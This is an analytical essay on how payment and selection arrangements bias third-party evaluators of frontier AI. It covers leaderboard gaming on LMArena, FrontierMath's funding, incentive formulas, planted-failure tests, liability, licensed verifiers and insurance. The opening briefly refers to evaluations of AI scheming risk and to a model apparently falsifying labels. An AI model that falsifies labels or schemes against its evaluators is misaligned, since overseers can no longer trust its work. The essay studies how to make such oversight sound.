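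In July 2026, Apollo reported no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. This can be true even if all of those models are unsafe, and such a comparison will sound reassuring whenever a new model is no worse than the last. The two reports needn't conflict, because Apollo may not yet have run the test behind the 36% figure, and falsified labels are not in themselves catastrophic.

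METR's November assessment of Anthropic caused alarm because it reported that AI was significantly speeding up the company's development of new models. People worried about AI building its own successors would see this as a danger. But the finding was not clearly unwelcome, because investors considering Anthropic's shares might have seen it as a reason to buy.

These cases show that evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill sometimes publish uncomfortable results, but not how often they hold back, because readers can't distinguish a softened finding from one that was mild to begin with. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. Readers would need to compare the private reports with the public one to see what difference this approval made.

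Later incidents provide some evidence about what evaluators missed, but not necessarily about why. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack because it arose much earlier in development. If so, an evaluator with no wish to please OpenAI would have missed it too.

### Leaderboards that developers can test on

Developers can also influence a comparison of their models without influencing any evaluator's judgement. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena, asks the public to vote for the better of two answers from different unnamed models. It ranks models by scores calculated from these votes, and a high rank is valuable publicity.

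*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that LMArena had let a few developers privately test many unreleased versions of their models and choose which results to publish. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Publishing only the best of several scores is a form of rating shopping. Luck alone could make a difference, since Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model and received scores 17 points apart. They also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, which a developer can use to train its models to win more votes.

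Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, so they also had an interest in the outcome. LMArena disputed parts of their analysis. It replied that private testing helps developers find the version people like best, and that it isn't unfair if one developer chooses to submit more versions than another. It also pointed out that it had published its policy on testing unreleased models.

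Part of this defence is reasonable. If a developer tests ten versions and releases the one that voters prefer, users get that version, and later votes gradually correct for luck. The defence fails if the public gets a different model. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick first appeared on the leaderboard in second place, but that entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena said that Meta had not followed the leaderboard's policy as intended, and changed the policy.

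LMArena began as an academic project and became a company in 2025. It started selling evaluations to developers and other businesses that September, and by December customers were spending at a rate of about $30 million a year, according to TechCrunch. There is no public evidence that paying customers receive better ranks, and manipulating votes would undermine the evaluations LMArena sells. It has more discretion over its rules, such as how many private tests to allow and how quickly to remove old models, and it could change the rankings by choosing rules that favor its largest customers.

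### A benchmark that OpenAI paid for

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI created with more than 60 mathematicians. OpenAI paid for it, but Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, far more than any earlier model. Some of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from revealing OpenAI's role sooner, and admitted that it should have insisted on being more open with the mathematicians.

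OpenAI's payment to Epoch didn't depend on o3's score, so it was not acceptance pay. But OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions, while its competitors could not. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on this material. Epoch also withheld the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI to check for an unfair advantage. If a model scored 25% on the problems whose solutions its developer had and 5% on equally difficult problems whose solutions were withheld, the gap would be strong evidence of such an advantage.

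Epoch later published a result less flattering to its funder. It tested o3 when OpenAI released the model to the public in April 2025, and got a score of about 10%. The lower score did not prove that the original claim was false, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model in December, with more computing power and on a different set of problems. Epoch did not need special access from OpenAI to run its test, since the model was already public.

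## Payment schemes that do not reward a pass

Most evaluators need the developer's money or permission, although Epoch AI needed neither when it tested the public version of o3. The threshold formula, (w − f + rV + eC) / (dL + eC), shows what a reform could change for evaluators that do. A new way of choosing and paying evaluators can reduce rV, the expected loss from annoying the client. New payment terms can close the gap between w, what the evaluator earns from a pass, and f, what it earns from a flag. Back-checks raise d, the chance that a false pass comes to light, and liability raises L, the evaluator's loss when it does.

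### Taking the choice away from developers

Under random assignment, a regulator keeps a list of qualified evaluators and draws one for each developer, and the developer can't refuse the choice. A flag then has no effect on who gets the next job, so rV falls to zero. In Gujarat, random assignment was part of the package that cut false reporting by about 80%.

Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. If only four are qualified and a developer needs an evaluation every three months, each will work for that developer about once a year. The developer could still reward a lenient evaluator with consulting work, or offer its staff jobs. Random assignment also removes an incentive to do good work, because an excellent evaluator is no more likely than a careless one to get the next assignment. The regulator would need some other way to measure quality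 and drop poor evaluators from the list.

With a pooled fund, developers still pay for evaluations, but someone else chooses the evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that each leading AI company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set the entry requirements for evaluators, select and pay them, and rotate them after a set period. Evaluators would also have a protected channel for reporting interference, and the fund would need a way to punish companies that retaliated.

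A company could still leave the fund over a bad report, but this would hurt the evaluator much less than losing a client. In the earlier example, an evaluator on a fixed fee had a threshold of 50% because a flag cost it 100 in expected future business. If the client instead left a fund that supported ten evaluators equally, the evaluator that raised the flag would lose only 10, and its threshold would be 60/300, or 20%. The other nine would also lose money and might urge it to be more diplomatic. Compulsory contributions would solve this problem.

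Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to provide the fund's first money and bring the founding members together. That would be the quickest way to start, but the companies could then influence the fund's rules before it had paid for any evaluations. The fund also couldn't make a developer open its systems to an evaluator it dislikes, because only a law or a binding contract can do that.

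A regulator could also use its own staff or appoint evaluators at its discretion, which would let it match their expertise to the system. But the government has preferences too. An official who expects blame for a disaster but not for a delayed launch may favour evaluators who flag too many problems, while a government anxious to stay ahead of a rival country may favour those who flag too few. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and speed.

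### When users pay

The people who rely on a verdict seem the natural ones to pay for it. When investors paid for S&P's ratings and issuers paid for Moody's, S&P was stricter. But investors also have interests besides accuracy, since those with a long position in a bond gain if its price rises and those with a short position gain if it falls.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* describes an experiment by Tang, Peytcheva and Li in which graduate business students acted as rating analysts. The students received a standard rating model's output for two companies and learned whether an important client of their agency held a long or a short position. They gave higher ratings when the client was long and lower ones when it was short. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated and likely to scrutinise the rating. Students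 may be more easily swayed than professionals, but they also had no real client to lose.

A real agency has at least had the opportunity for this bias. In 2013, the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, for falsely stating that it did not know whether its subscribers held long or short positions. The agency's founder, who was also its main analyst, had received this information on at least three occasions.

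Fazeli, in *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found signs that Egan-Jones favoured the high-yield bonds that insurers like to buy. Compared with Moody's ratings of the same bonds, Egan-Jones's ratings were more favourable to those with higher yields, especially where a better rating could reduce the capital an insurer needed. Egan-Jones may have honestly thought the market too pessimistic about these bonds, but that alone shouldn't make its ratings more favourable where they could reduce an insurer's capital requirement.

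Having users pay for evaluation works best before they have committed to a product, and when no rule rewards them for holding a certificate. A hospital choosing between two medical chatbots would want an evaluator to find their failures. It might want this less once it had installed one and assured its board that the chatbot was safe. If a law let hospitals use only certified chatbots, it might just want the certificate.

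Users also have reason to let someone else pay. Suppose an audit costs $500,000 and is worth $5,000 to each of 500 hospitals. Together they would gain $2.5 million, but no single hospital would buy it. Large customers could instead demand that developers get audits, as Miles Brundage suggested to Fortune (2026) in January. That would increase the demand for audits, but the developer could still hire a lenient auditor unless the customers chose the auditor.

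### Equal pay or more back-checks?

Equal pay for a pass and a flag is simple to introduce, and some laws already forbid paying auditors fees that depend on the result. Back-checks are harder to organise, and the threshold model shows how many would be needed to have the same effect as equal pay.

Take the earlier evaluator that earned 100 only for a pass and had a threshold of 150%, with dL and eC both at 50 and L at 1,000, so that one false pass in 20 came to light. Suppose a regulator wants a threshold of 30%, which was low enough to catch all three faulty answers in the earlier batch of ten. It needs

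150 / (1,000d + 50) = 0.30

which gives d = 0.45. Back-checks would have to raise the chance of exposure from 5% to 45%. If a back-check always recognises a false pass, and 5% of the unchecked ones still come to light by themselves, someone has to recheck about 42% of the evaluator's passes.

Equal pay lowers the threshold from 150% to 50% without any back-checks. Under acceptance pay, lowering it to 50% would take back-checks on about 21% of passes. Equal pay combined with back-checks on 7% of passes would meet the regulator's target of 30%.

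| Payment | Passes rechecked | Chance that a false pass is exposed | Flagging threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for a pass | None | 5% | 150%: never flags |
| Only for a pass | 20% | 24% | 52% |
| Only for a pass | 42% | 45% | 30% |
| Same for either verdict | None | 5% | 50% |
| Same for either verdict | 7% | 12% | 30% |
| Same for either verdict | 20% | 24% | 17% |

If a back-check costs as much as the original evaluation, rechecking 42% of passes instead of 7% raises the total cost by about a third. Equal pay for passes and flags adds only the fees for flagged items. Keeping acceptance pay and trying to control its effects with checks would therefore be wasteful.

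These figures are for an evaluator who loses as much from failing a back-check as from a public scandal. If the evaluator loses only 200 from a failed back-check, even rechecking every pass would raise dL to no more than about 250, and the threshold under acceptance pay would stay near 50%. The back-checker also needs a reason to be honest. A back-checker whom the developer chooses and pays has the same conflict of interest as the evaluator.

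Like any fixed fee, paying an evaluator the same for a pass or a fail gives it no reason to search hard for problems, and it could still lose its next contract by failing an output. The rating agencies' 2008 agreements came too late to show how well even partly guaranteed fees work.

### Paying for accuracy

An accuracy bonus can give evaluators the missing reason to search for errors. The buyer checks a sample of verdicts and pays extra for the correct ones. One such bonus seems to have made auditors in Gujarat more honest, and others improved proofreading on Mechanical Turk.

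However, a bonus that treats the two kinds of error alike can only move the threshold towards 50%. Let b be the average value of the bonus for a correct verdict, after allowing for the chance that nobody checks it. An evaluator that passes an item earns b if it is sound, and one that flags it earns b if it is faulty, so the threshold becomes

(w − f + eC + b) / (dL + eC + 2b).

With acceptance pay and the losses used above, a bonus of 100 lowers the threshold from 150% to 83%, and a bonus of 400 lowers it to 61%. No bonus of this kind lowers it below 50%, because the bonus rewards the evaluator for choosing the verdict more likely to be right. A medical chatbot needs a lower threshold, since even a 30% chance of a dangerous answer deserves a flag. Gujarat's bonus didn't have this limitation because it depended on how accurate the auditors' measurements were, not on whether a pass or fail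 verdict was correct.

Paying extra for flags can lower the threshold further, but the fee needs to be set carefully. Suppose an evaluator earns 100 for either verdict and has a threshold of 50%. Paying it 120 for a flag lowers the threshold to 30%. Paying it 150 lowers the threshold to zero, so the evaluator does best by flagging everything. Setting the fee 30 too high could therefore leave the developer with a flood of false alarms.

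Paying the extra money only when someone confirms the fault is safer. The threshold is then 50/(100 + g), where g is the bonus for a confirmed flag. A bonus of 67 gives the desired 30%, and even a bonus of 400 leaves the threshold at 10%. As long as the confirmation is reliable, an evaluator never gains by flagging an item it knows is sound. In most bounty programmes the developer confirms the fault, but it shouldn't do so here.

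### Planting failures

An evaluator's client, or preferably a fund or regulator, can also mix items already known to be faulty into the work. The evaluator doesn't know which items are tests, and it loses money or future assignments if it approves a faulty one.

When genuine faults are rare, planting failures can take much less work than back-checking. Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000 answers, ten of them faulty. To reach the 45% chance of exposure calculated above, a back-checker would have to recheck more than 400 answers. Planting about eight faulty answers would have almost the same effect. An evaluator that found a fault would know that eight of the 18 faulty answers in the batch, or 44%, were tests. Passing any one of them would therefore be risky, even though less than 1% of all the answers were planted.

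This works only if the planted failures look like real ones. An evaluator that learned to recognise the planted failures could flag all eight and pass the other ten. The sample is also too small to measure skill, since an evaluator that catches 90% of such failures will catch all eight only 43% of the time. A client might therefore wait for results from several batches before dismissing anyone.

Planted failures also cover only faults that somebody has already thought of. They work much better for annotators and AI graders, who judge thousands of similar items, than for auditors who examine a whole company. Testing an auditor this way would require building a model with a hidden defect or persuading a developer to conceal a real weakness in its procedures. Either would be expensive, and an auditor who inspects one company a year would meet very few such tests.

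### Making evaluators liable

If customers could sue an evaluator over a false pass, L would rise. But if one false pass in 20 came to light, L would have to rise from 1,000 to 9,000 for an evaluator paid only on acceptance to have a threshold of 30%. With equal pay, an L of about 2,300 would be enough.

An evaluator can't lose more than it has. If a court awards damages of 9,000 against a small auditing firm worth 2,000, the firm can pay only 2,000, so its expected loss from a false pass is still only 100. Under acceptance pay its threshold would be 100%, so it would pass even an item it was almost sure was faulty. Heavy liability could also drive careful firms out of the market or lead them to fill their reports with warnings. Brundage and colleagues suggest legally protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, while making sure that someone is still responsible.

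### The dispute over licensed verifiers

In 2026, American lawmakers took up a plan for the government to license private evaluators called independent verification organisations (IVOs). The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the plan to Gillian Hadfield's idea of "regulatory markets" and to Dean Ball's "private governance", which the non-profit Fathom turned into model legislation. The government would decide the safety results it wanted, and IVOs would compete to certify that developers had achieved them.

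Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that detailed rules would soon be out of date. Private verifiers, they say, could change their methods more quickly. Fathom also stresses that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved inadequate.

An August 2026 article in Fortune compared the plan to independent checks in other industries, and pointed out that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. But they do hire and pay their auditors. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

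The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would require large developers to get a yearly outside audit of whether they followed their own safety framework, and would bar them from making the auditor's pay depend on the result. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework was good enough. The bill has no similar rule on pay for IVOs, though it would require the Commerce Department to write rules on their conflicts of interest.

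Several of its provisions would make it harder for an IVO to be lenient. The IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't hide it as employers in New York can. The government could order extra assessments to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, which would work as back-checks if it did so often. It would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO showed that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This exception gives the IVO a reason to flag weaknesses, and perhaps to flag too many.

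The threat of revocation may be weak when failures are rarely discovered. Suppose an IVO that flags a problem has a 20% chance of losing a $10 million contract, an expected loss of $2 million. If a lax approval gives it a 1% chance of losing its licence, the licence must be worth more than $200 million for that risk to outweigh the risk to the contract.

The bill also weakens the other deterrent, legal liability. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving a model it had assessed, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few firms would verify a frontier model if one mistake could bring claims for billions of dollars, so some protection is probably necessary. But this immunity would also protect an IVO that had been careless.

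The Institute for Law & AI objects that developers would typically choose and pay their IVOs. A developer could then favour a lenient one, and competition might make this worse, as it did among New York's garages. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom leaves open whether there should be one IVO or many, and accepts that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than compulsory verification. With a single compulsory IVO, a developer could not switch to a more lenient one, but everyone would depend on that organisation's methods, including any mistakes in them.

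State proposals have gone further in rewarding developers for a pass. California's SB 813, which failed, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private organisation. Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs) in a pilot. A certificate from one of them would help a company in court but would not protect it completely. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

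A certificate that helps in court is valuable to a developer even if nobody believes it, just as a high rating is valuable to an insurer if it reduces the capital the insurer needs. If certificates protected developers completely from lawsuits, false passes might also be harder to discover, because lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents, and those documents would stay private if the certificate ended the case early.

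None of the federal proposals is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the bill, which went to House committees on 23 July. Lori Trahan has since revised it, but her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use IVOs and would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. In California, a new bill, the Assure Act, would put outside auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

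### Insurance instead of a hired referee

The Institute for Law & AI proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer loses money if a developer's models cause harm, so it has a reason to find out how dangerous they are. It could employ its own evaluators or hire outside ones, and those evaluators would work for a company that wants to know about faults.

Suppose an insurer sells $1 billion of cover to a developer whose model has a 1% chance each year of causing a loss that large. The insurer should expect to pay $10 million a year in claims. If a lenient evaluator puts the chance at 0.2%, it will expect to pay only $2 million and may undercharge by $8 million a year. The insurer would be foolish to keep rehiring that evaluator. The Institute for Law & AI adds in another post that insurers profit from any reduction in risk after they have sold a policy, which is why car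 insurers pay for safety training and monitor how people drive.

The insurer's interests match the public's only up to the limit of the policy. If a catastrophe would cause $50 billion of damage, an insurer with $1 billion at stake gains nothing from a safeguard that reduces the damage to $5 billion without making the catastrophe less likely. It also has little reason to worry about harm that never leads to a claim, such as bad medical advice that nobody traces to a chatbot. Higher compulsory cover would help with the first problem, but insurers have limited capital, and covering rare, enormous losses ties up a lot of it.

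Developers could also shop among insurers. The one that most underestimates the risk will offer the cheapest policy and tend to win the business. Unlike a rating agency, the insurer pays for its mistake, but perhaps not for many years. Insurers in other markets have knowingly charged too little to gain customers.

Many insurers are moving away from covering AI risks. New standard forms that exclude these risks took effect in January 2026, according to Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*, although Google has arranged cover for some of its cloud customers with Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes much of this retreat to missing information. Insurers can't see which models their customers use, or whether the safeguards customers describe exist.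 Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers never developed a good way to verify their customers' security.

The cyber example counts against the Institute's proposal because those insurers also had their own money at stake. A legal duty to give insurers access, or larger potential losses, might change the result. The two sides' plans could also be combined, since insurers need somebody to inspect AI systems and licensed IVOs need a client other than the developer. If the law required insurance and let the insurer choose the IVO, the developer would still pay through its premium but could no longer pick the IVO directly. It could still pick the insurer, so the insurer would need enough at stake to resist hiring a lenient IVO.

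### While developers still pay

Brundage and colleagues regard payment by the audited company as a risk that the industry should deal with before it grows much larger. They called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026 and proposed several safeguards for the meantime.

Standard contracts would give every auditor similar access and publication rights, so a developer would gain less by looking for one that accepted weaker terms. Auditors would publish their financial ties and keep auditing separate from consulting. Lead auditors would own no shares in the company they audited. People who moved between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before working on that developer's audits. Because experts are scarce, Brundage and colleagues would allow recent employees to help with a narrow technical question if someone else led the audit.

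They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that the United States set up after Enron to oversee the auditors of public companies. It would check the quality of audits and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Of their safeguards, this one could raise d the most, if the board repeated some of the tests as well as reading the paperwork.

The proposals have backers with a stake in their adoption. Brundage founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes frontier AI auditing. AVERI's funders, according to Fortune, include Fathom, which backs licensed verifiers, and the AI Underwriting Company, which could benefit if insurers began to require audits. These interests don't make the safeguards less sensible, and most of the safeguards are already standard in financial auditing.

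The limit on how much of its revenue an auditor can get from one client may be the hardest to apply. An auditor that earns the same amount from every client needs at least seven clients to keep each below 15% of its revenue, and more than ten to keep each below 10%. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. An auditor that earned the same amount from all six, and had no other clients, would get almost 17% of its revenue from each. Brundage and colleagues recognise this difficulty and suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also work for smaller AI companies.

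The six companies' accord with the Trump administration, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding, gives them until 31 December 2026 to hire auditors. Brundage and colleagues had hoped that by then the industry would be moving away from companies hiring their own auditors.
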